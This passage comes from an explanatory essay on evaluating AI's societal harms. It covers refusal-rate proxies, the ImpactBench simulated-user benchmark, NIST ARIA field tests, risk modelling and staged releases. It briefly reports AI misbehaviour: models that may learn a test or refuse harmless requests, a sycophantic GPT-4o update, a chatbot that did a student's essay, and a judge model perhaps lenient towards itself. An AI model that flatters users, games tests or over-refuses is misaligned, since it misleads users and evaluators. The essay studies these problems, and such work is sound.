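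Proxies for society-wide harms are also harder to check than medical ones. A medical trial can give half its patients a placebo and count the deaths, but researchers cannot randomly withhold AI from half of a national labour market. Even a trial across many towns would be imperfect, because people and jobs move between them. Researchers may also have no agreed outcome to check a proxy against, since something like trust in institutions is harder to count than deaths.

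AI developers have some advantages over drug companies. They can run a test thousands of times, which isn't possible with patients. They can also compare two versions of a model on real traffic and quickly withdraw the worse one, if they still control the weights. OpenAI did a small check of this kind when it compared GPT-5's improvement on hard mental health test cases with its improvement in real use.

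### Five conditions for a sound proxy

These cases suggest what someone should be able to show before relying on a proxy:

1. A causal path from the proxy to the harm, written out so that others can object to a particular link. BP could not have drawn one from handrails to overfilled towers.
2. Evidence that changing the proxy changes the outcome. A correlation between the two is weaker, as CAST showed.
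3. Resistance to gaming by developers, by users and by the model itself, since Goodhart's law applies to any score that people have a reason to improve.
4. A stated range of use, including the models, people and settings for which the evidence holds.
5. Checks after release, with a commitment in advance to act if they contradict the proxy.

Few AI measurements meet all five criteria, but not every decision requires that. A proxy used to decide on an inexpensive, reversible step, such as more testing, can be much weaker than one used to declare a model safe.

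| Condition | Refusal rate | Uplift study | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal path | Short when almost any use of the reply does harm, long when harm depends on context | AI help improves people's performance, which could make an attack more likely to succeed | More compute tends to bring more ability, which makes some harms possible |
| Changes predict outcomes | Some evidence for replies in real use, little for harm | Direct evidence on people's performance, none on real attacks | Good evidence for ability among similar models, little for harm |
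| Resistance to gaming | Weak, because developers can train on similar requests | Better, though badly chosen tasks could hide an effect | Large training runs are hard to hide, but distillation can avoid them |
| Range of use | The topics, languages and length of conversation tested | The models, participants and tasks in the study | Models built with similar methods at about the same time |
| Checks after release | Samples of real conversations | New trials as models and users improve | Comparison with capability tests and actual use |

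A refusal rate is better for detecting that a model has become less safe than for showing that it has become safer. Suppose a developer runs the same test with the same scorer on two versions of a model, and refusals of requests for child sexual abuse material fall from 99% to 90%. The developer should hold back the new version, because nearly every reply that complies with such a request does harm. A rise from 97% to 99% on a mixed set of requests is much weaker evidence of progress, because the model may have learned the test or may be refusing more of everything. Publishing the refusal rate for harmless requests as well would at least expose the second problem.

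A large enough uplift study can support a bigger decision, such as whether a model needs extra safeguards against novices. At the low success rates that Hong and colleagues found, a study would need roughly 300 to 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their trial had about 77 per group. A developer should therefore decide in advance how large an effect would worry it and recruit enough people to detect an effect of that size. Even then, the result applies only to novices and becomes outdated as models improve.

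Training compute is good enough for deciding which developers must test their models and report the results, which is its main use in the EU and California. If a law covers a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary work. But compute is a poor reason to call a smaller model safe. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly come from refining models after their initial training and from letting them use more computing power when they answer. Training compute doesn't include the computing power used to answer. For the fall in junior hiring, compute doesn't meet even the first condition, because whether employers stop taking on trainees depends on what a model costs and how well it fits the work, not on how much compute was used to train it.

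## Measuring closer to the harm

Evaluators who find a proxy too weak can measure something closer to the harm. They can test how a model behaves over a whole conversation, observe people using it, or compare groups with different access to it. They can also combine the evidence in a mathematical model of how the harm would occur.

| Method | What it observes | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
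| Simulated users | A model's replies to another model that plays a person | Computing, and experts to check a sample | Any effect on a person |
| Field testing | People using a system on set tasks | Recruiting people and labelling their conversations | Effects that need more time or wide adoption |
| Risk modelling | Nothing new, since it combines existing evidence | Experts' time | Paths to harm that nobody has thought of |
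| Population studies | What happens to people with different access | Time, and cooperation from whoever holds the data | Harm before release, and often its cause |

### Simulated users

ImpactBench, a public benchmark released in October 2026, tests how models treat the people who talk to them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes its 809 metrics, each covering one behaviour. A model passes 460 of them by showing a desirable behaviour, such as inviting a user to think through a decision, and the other 349 by avoiding an undesirable one, such as using pet names.

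The test has three steps, all of which AI models carry out:

1. One model writes three scenarios for each metric and adapts each scenario for a teenager and an adult.
2. A second model plays the user for up to six turns. It has a hidden aim of drawing out a failure, and at set points it makes a planned move, such as mentioning a deadline.
3. A third model reads the whole conversation and judges whether the behaviour occurred.

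This gives 809 × 3 × 2 = 4,854 scenarios. With ten models, the researchers collected 48,540 conversations.

| Area | Showed desirable behaviour | Avoided undesirable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skills | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |

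The models differed more in avoiding undesirable behaviour, where pass rates ranged from 29.8% to 68.4%, than in showing desirable behaviour, where they ranged from 59.2% to 75.1%. Results for learning were the worst on both. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline, and the model eventually wrote the entire essay.

Longer conversations can reveal failures that single replies don't. When a simulated user asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra about a job offer in another city, the model first suggested ways to weigh the options. The user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, so the model wrote "Turn down this offer." When the user challenged this, the model went back to discussing the trade-offs. A test that scored only the first or last reply would have missed the failure.

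The researchers asked 19 outside experts to check a sample of the conversations. The AI judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. Only four metrics had enough reviewers for a majority verdict. At nine conversations per metric, the figure seems to come from agreement on 30 of 36 conversations. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 92%.

The experts also disagreed with one another. On those four metrics, two experts gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, and they agreed least about whether a model had supported a user's learning step by step. Experts judged the sample conversations an adequate test of the metric in 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure in ten, and judged them inadequate in three.

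The choice of judge also casts doubt on the results. GPT-5.6 Luna judged all the conversations and was also one of the ten models tested. It ranked second on both kinds of metric, just behind GPT-5.6 Terra. Both models may have deserved their rankings, but a judge may also be lenient towards behaviour it shares, as when models accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

ImpactBench has no human participants, so it is still a proxy for effects on people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass a metric on supporting independence without making anyone more independent. Linking metric results to effects on people requires separate evidence, and the existing evidence is mixed. In the four-week British trial of friendlier and less friendly chatbots, the friendlier versions neither improved nor worsened people's emotional and social health. A model that fails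 the metric on pet names may therefore do no measurable harm in a month, though it might over several years.

The failure rates also don't show how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use. The team's reviewers rated the simulated users' pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they checked. Real people may give up sooner or carry on for months. On one benchmark about intruding on users' planning, all ten models failed every test of undesirable behaviour. The researchers want to check the scoring before they attribute the failures to the models.

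The public website presents the results as an "AI Nutrition Label", with a letter grade for "Overall Impact". The comparison with food overstates the evidence, because nutrition researchers have studied how salt affects blood pressure in many trials, but nobody has done comparable work on most of these 809 behaviours. The individual metrics are more useful than the grade, because a teacher can look up whether a model tends to do pupils' work for them and read the conversations behind the result.

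### Field tests with people

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to include people in its testing through its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which examines each application at three levels. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes these as model testing to confirm what an application can do, red teaming to stress-test it, and field testing to see how people use it normally. A fixed set of prompts can't reveal whether an interaction contributed to a positive or negative impact, how often, or for whom, but NIST says in an overview of the programme that field testing can.

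For the first pilot, five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The testers didn't work with dangerous material. They used three harmless tasks, each of which stood in for a more serious risk:

- **TV Spoilers.** The application should discuss a series without giving away the plot. This stands in for protecting private or dangerous information.
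- **Meal Planner.** The application should respect a user's diet. This stands in for risks from personalised AI, such as harmful bias.
- **Pathfinder.** The application should give correct travel information. This stands in for confident false statements.

These tasks are safe for volunteers, but they add another proxy. An application that doesn't reveal the end of a television series may not protect someone's medical records equally well.

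NIST (2025) published example results on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. The scores combine the testers' questionnaire answers with specialists' labels for the conversations.

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
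| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

In these examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three. Fixed prompts made application C look much riskier than field testing did, and made B look safer. This fits the idea that tests of the model alone can err in both directions, but the evidence is thin because the levels use partly different questions and NIST is still working out how to measure the uncertainty in the scores. NIST also warns against comparing the applications, since each did a different task.

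Judging the conversations was difficult too. Across 508 conversations, the labellers made 964 judgements about risk before a calibration step. They found a broken rule in 185 cases and none in 445, and they couldn't tell in 111. In the other 223, they never reached that question. In the calibrated set, they found a broken rule in 49 cases and none in 218, a rate of about 18%. That isn't the rate for ordinary use, because in some conversations testers were trying to break the rules. Withholding harmless information also counted as breaking a rule.

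Even the field tests did not measure outcomes. After planning a meal, people rated how likely they were to cook it, but nobody checked what they ate. The tests could be extended to record what people do at home, but that would cost much more.

Public programmes also depend on publishing their results. In October 2024, about 40 researchers took part in a two-day ARIA red-teaming exercise and found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the results remained unpublished, reportedly for political reasons.

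*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much larger system of this kind. Reva Schwartz had earlier helped write ARIA's plan. The proposal distinguishes first-order effects, a system's immediate outputs, from second-order effects, the longer-term results of using it. Benchmarks measure only first-order effects. To study second-order effects, evaluators and the people concerned would start by agreeing on the problem, the outcomes they expect and the evidence they need. Red teams would then look for failures, and field tests would show how often those failures happen in normal use.

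In these field tests, hundreds or thousands of people would use a system repeatedly over days or weeks. Evaluators would assign versions at random, conceal which version each person had, and record what people did as well as what the system wrote. Testing hubs would bring together experts from universities, companies and civil society groups to develop the methods. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning* (Briggs, Westling and Skeadas) sets out similar activities for testing systems where organisations use them.

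Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that many people see such work as slow and expensive compared with benchmarking. It needs ethical review, and red teamers need protection from disturbing material. The researchers also concede that results, even from thousands of people, "do not automatically ladder up to societal insights". For example, a field test could follow trainee accountants for six weeks and find that an AI assistant helps them learn. It wouldn't show whether accountancy firms will hire fewer trainees, because the employers who make that decision weren't in the test.

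### Risk models

Risk modeling is an attempt to close that gap by calculation. Engineers developed the approach for systems whose worst failures are too rare to count. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke a reactor accident down into smaller events, such as a failed pump, and combined their probabilities. A fault tree traces an accident back to everything that could cause it, while an event tree follows one initial failure through each safeguard that might stop it.

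Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace how this work and later methods from cybersecurity might apply to AI. One cybersecurity method, called FAIR, splits a risk into how often attackers try, how vulnerable the target is, and how much a successful attack costs. For AI, the model also needs a term for what the AI system adds:

added loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × added chance of success × loss per success

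Suppose a new model helps unskilled criminals break into small firms' computers and demand a ransom. The next table uses invented figures. It gives a best estimate and an error factor for each input, with a 90% chance that the true value lies between the estimate divided by that factor and the estimate multiplied by it.

| Input | What it represents | Best estimate | Could be wrong by a factor of |
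|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Actors | 1,000 | 3 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | Exposure | 10 | 2 |
| Added chance of success | Capability | 1 percentage point | 10 |
| Loss per success | Severity | $200,000 | 5 |

The best estimates multiply to $20 million a year. If every input were at its lowest value, the answer would be about $67,000, and if every input were at its highest, it would be $6 billion. Independent errors partly cancel out, so both extremes are unlikely. If each input follows a lognormal distribution, in which being too high by some factor is as likely as being too low by it, the logarithms of the four factors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

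log F = √[(log 3)² + (log 2)² + (log 10)² + (log 5)²], so F ≈ 22

The 90% range runs from about $0.9 million to $440 million. A few very bad outcomes raise the average to more than $100 million, far above the middle estimate of $20 million. A company that budgeted for the middle estimate would be ignoring most of the expected loss.

The model can also be used to compare measurements. If an uplift study cut the uncertainty about capability from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2, the overall uncertainty would fall from a factor of 22 to about 9. Knowing the exact number of attempts would lower it only to about 20, so the uplift study is clearly more useful for this risk.

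But the calculation assumes the inputs are independent, and they may not be. If easier attacks attract more criminals, the first and third inputs rise together. If they moved in perfect step, the overall factor would grow from 22 to about 46. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others, can represent such links. But they need an estimate for every link, and experts often struggle to provide reliable ones.

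*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) responds to this lack of data by having assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of assigning exact probabilities. Assessors trace paths forwards from a system's abilities to its effects on society and backwards from those effects to the system. A workbook combines the results in a report card. Assessors also write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, so someone who disagrees can challenge a particular assumption, which is hard to do with an overall verdict of "low risk".

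The assumptions in a risk model can be wrong even when they are written down. Risk models work well for reactors partly because engineers know most of the ways a reactor can fail. A general-purpose AI system has far more uses, can fail in ways that look like success, and changes with every update. A risk model also covers only the paths to harm that somebody has put into it, so three careful assessors might all produce precise-looking reports that omit emotional dependence on a chatbot because none of them thought of it.

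Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and listed unsolved problems in risk modelling, including how to combine different kinds of evidence, how detailed a model should be, how to keep track of assumptions, who should build and check the models, and how to tell whether a model is good. The last problem is especially difficult for rare disasters. If a model predicts one catastrophe in 200 years, ten years without one barely test it. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use "state of the art" risk modelling, although experts haven't agreed on what that is.

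The list mostly covers cyberattacks, weapons and some forms of loss of control, and leaves out job losses and biased algorithms. Someone could write a similar equation for junior hiring, with terms for how many employers adopt AI and how many trainee posts each one cuts. But simply multiplying the terms would describe hiring poorly, because they would keep changing one another's values as employers watch one another, wages adjust and governments respond.

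### Comparing populations

The most direct way to study emerging risks is to assess what happens to people after an AI system is released, according to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agreed list of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The Consensus also says that high confidence is fundamentally hard to reach this way because the effects are diffuse and systemic. Researchers may observe the outcome they care about, such as fewer young people in work, and still be unable to say what caused it.

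Some harms avoid this problem because the harm itself is evidence that AI was involved. The Consensus cites a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in a year. Researchers can count these cases by asking children, and they don't have to rule out other causes, such as interest rates or a pandemic. Job losses and loneliness have many possible causes, so counting them isn't enough to show that AI was responsible.

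A staged release, in which the developer gives a new version to a small group of users before releasing it more widely, can provide the missing comparison. If the developer picks the early users at random, they should differ from the others only in which version they have. Researchers then don't need the assumption, used in the payroll study of young workers, that two different groups would have changed in the same way without AI.

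OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update used this design but compared ratings and usage. The same test could have compared how often users still wanted to quit their jobs a month later. Measuring a different outcome may therefore improve such tests more than changing their design, although someone has to choose the outcome in advance and wait to measure it.

Developers can also run larger trials than anyone else. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. A trial would need about a million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative fall in that share. No university could recruit that many, but a developer with 800 million weekly users could include eight million by releasing a change to 1% of them.

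Staged releases have limits. A developer can't ethically give people a version that it expects to hurt them, so the method suits choices between versions that both seem safe. Users in the comparison group may switch to a rival's chatbot. A commercial rollout may also last only a few days, while dependence or lost skill takes months to appear. To detect those harms, the developer should keep each group on its version for longer than it would like.

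Effects that spread from one person to another are even harder to measure. If AI makes job applications easy to write, applicants who don't use it suffer too, so comparing applicants who use AI with those who don't would give the wrong answer. Researchers would have to randomise whole employers or towns. For example, a company that sells hiring software could randomly choose which customers receive a new screening model first, then compare whom the two groups of customers hire. It would need hundreds of customers for a clear result, no matter how many people applied to them.

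### Who holds the data

Several organisations each hold part of the data needed to measure harm. Developers have users' conversations, employers have job applications, payroll companies and tax offices know who is in work, and health services know who is ill. A study usually needs data from at least two of these sources. The payroll study, for example, lacked data on which firms had adopted AI, and the Danish study had to rely on a survey to find out which workers used chatbots.

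Linking people's private conversations to their medical histories would fill such gaps, but the combined file would be dangerous if it leaked. Researchers can ask people for permission, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse. A statistics office could instead link the records itself and release only totals. Developers would still have to hand over the usage data, and few laws require this.

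Conversation records also leave out everyone who doesn't use AI. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, puts that number at about 6.8 billion people. AI still affects some of them, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software or a girl whose classmate makes a deepfake of her. Neither would appear in a developer's records as a user who was harmed.

Public data can sometimes give early warning without anyone's cooperation. The Consensus describes a study of Reddit posts about ChatGPT, in which discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. The posts can't show how common dependence was, because people who post about a chatbot aren't typical users, but OpenAI could still have learned from them what to look for.

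Government institutes have so far done more to develop methods than to track effects. In August 2026, NIST opened a 60-day comment period on TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework named after "test, evaluation, verification and validation" (NIST, 2026). The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organisations can adapt to the risks and aims of their own systems. On 18 September, NIST also published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations.

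Neither of these produces regular figures on how AI is affecting the public. An ARIA design document from NIST mentions that the programme might later examine broader effects, such as those on the workforce, if resources allow. Official employment surveys do record outcomes, but researchers using them have had to estimate AI's role from the kind of work people do.

### Whether governance should come first

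Some critics think better measurement is the wrong priority. Berman, Cooper and colleagues, in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (2024), criticise the lists of possible harms that evaluators use to decide what to test. They argue that an impact depends on where and how people use a system, so nobody can predict it from the model alone. They also argue that some impacts have no common scale, and that whoever writes the list decides which concerns count, which gives AI developers power over communities that had no say.

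Berman and colleagues' main example concerns Indigenous languages. Evaluators may find that a language model works badly in Māori and conclude that this is unfair to Māori speakers. The obvious remedy is to collect more Māori text, but some Māori communities regard their language data as knowledge that they should control, and care more about passing it on to their children than about having a better chatbot. Raising the accuracy score would then mean giving up something that the score doesn't measure. There is no correct way to weigh the two that an evaluator could discover, so Berman and colleagues think the community should decide.

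They therefore want institutions in which affected people can deliberate and hold developers to account, with evaluation as one input. They accept that lists of harms and other measurement tools can be useful once representative governance is in place, but they don't explain how such institutions would work in practice.

The objection applies strongly to single grades. ImpactBench's overall score combines flattery, legal advice and environmental information, and its ranking of models changes somewhat with the weight given to each benchmark. The ransomware calculation had a common scale only because it left out everything except money. If it had included a cancelled hospital operation, someone would have had to put a price on it.

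It applies much less to separate measurements. A community deciding whether to allow an AI tutor in its schools will want to know whether pupils learn more, how they do without it, and who can read their conversations. The community can decide how to weigh the answers, but it can't get them by deliberating. Without evidence, the developer's account of its own product would probably have the most influence, which is the imbalance of power that Berman and colleagues want to correct.

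Waiting to measure can also mean that the evidence arrives after the harm. The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, worked for years on the psychological and social risks of social media, and says that the strongest evidence "came too late" for the generation that grew up with it. A school system can decide later how much independent writing matters, but to know what changed, it has to test pupils' writing before it introduces the tutor.

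The two sides agree on more than the phrase "governance first" suggests. Affected people can help choose the outcomes before a study begins, and researchers can report each outcome separately instead of adding them up. In the Māori case, researchers would ask the community whether it wants the model tested in its language, and who would own the recordings, before calculating an accuracy score.
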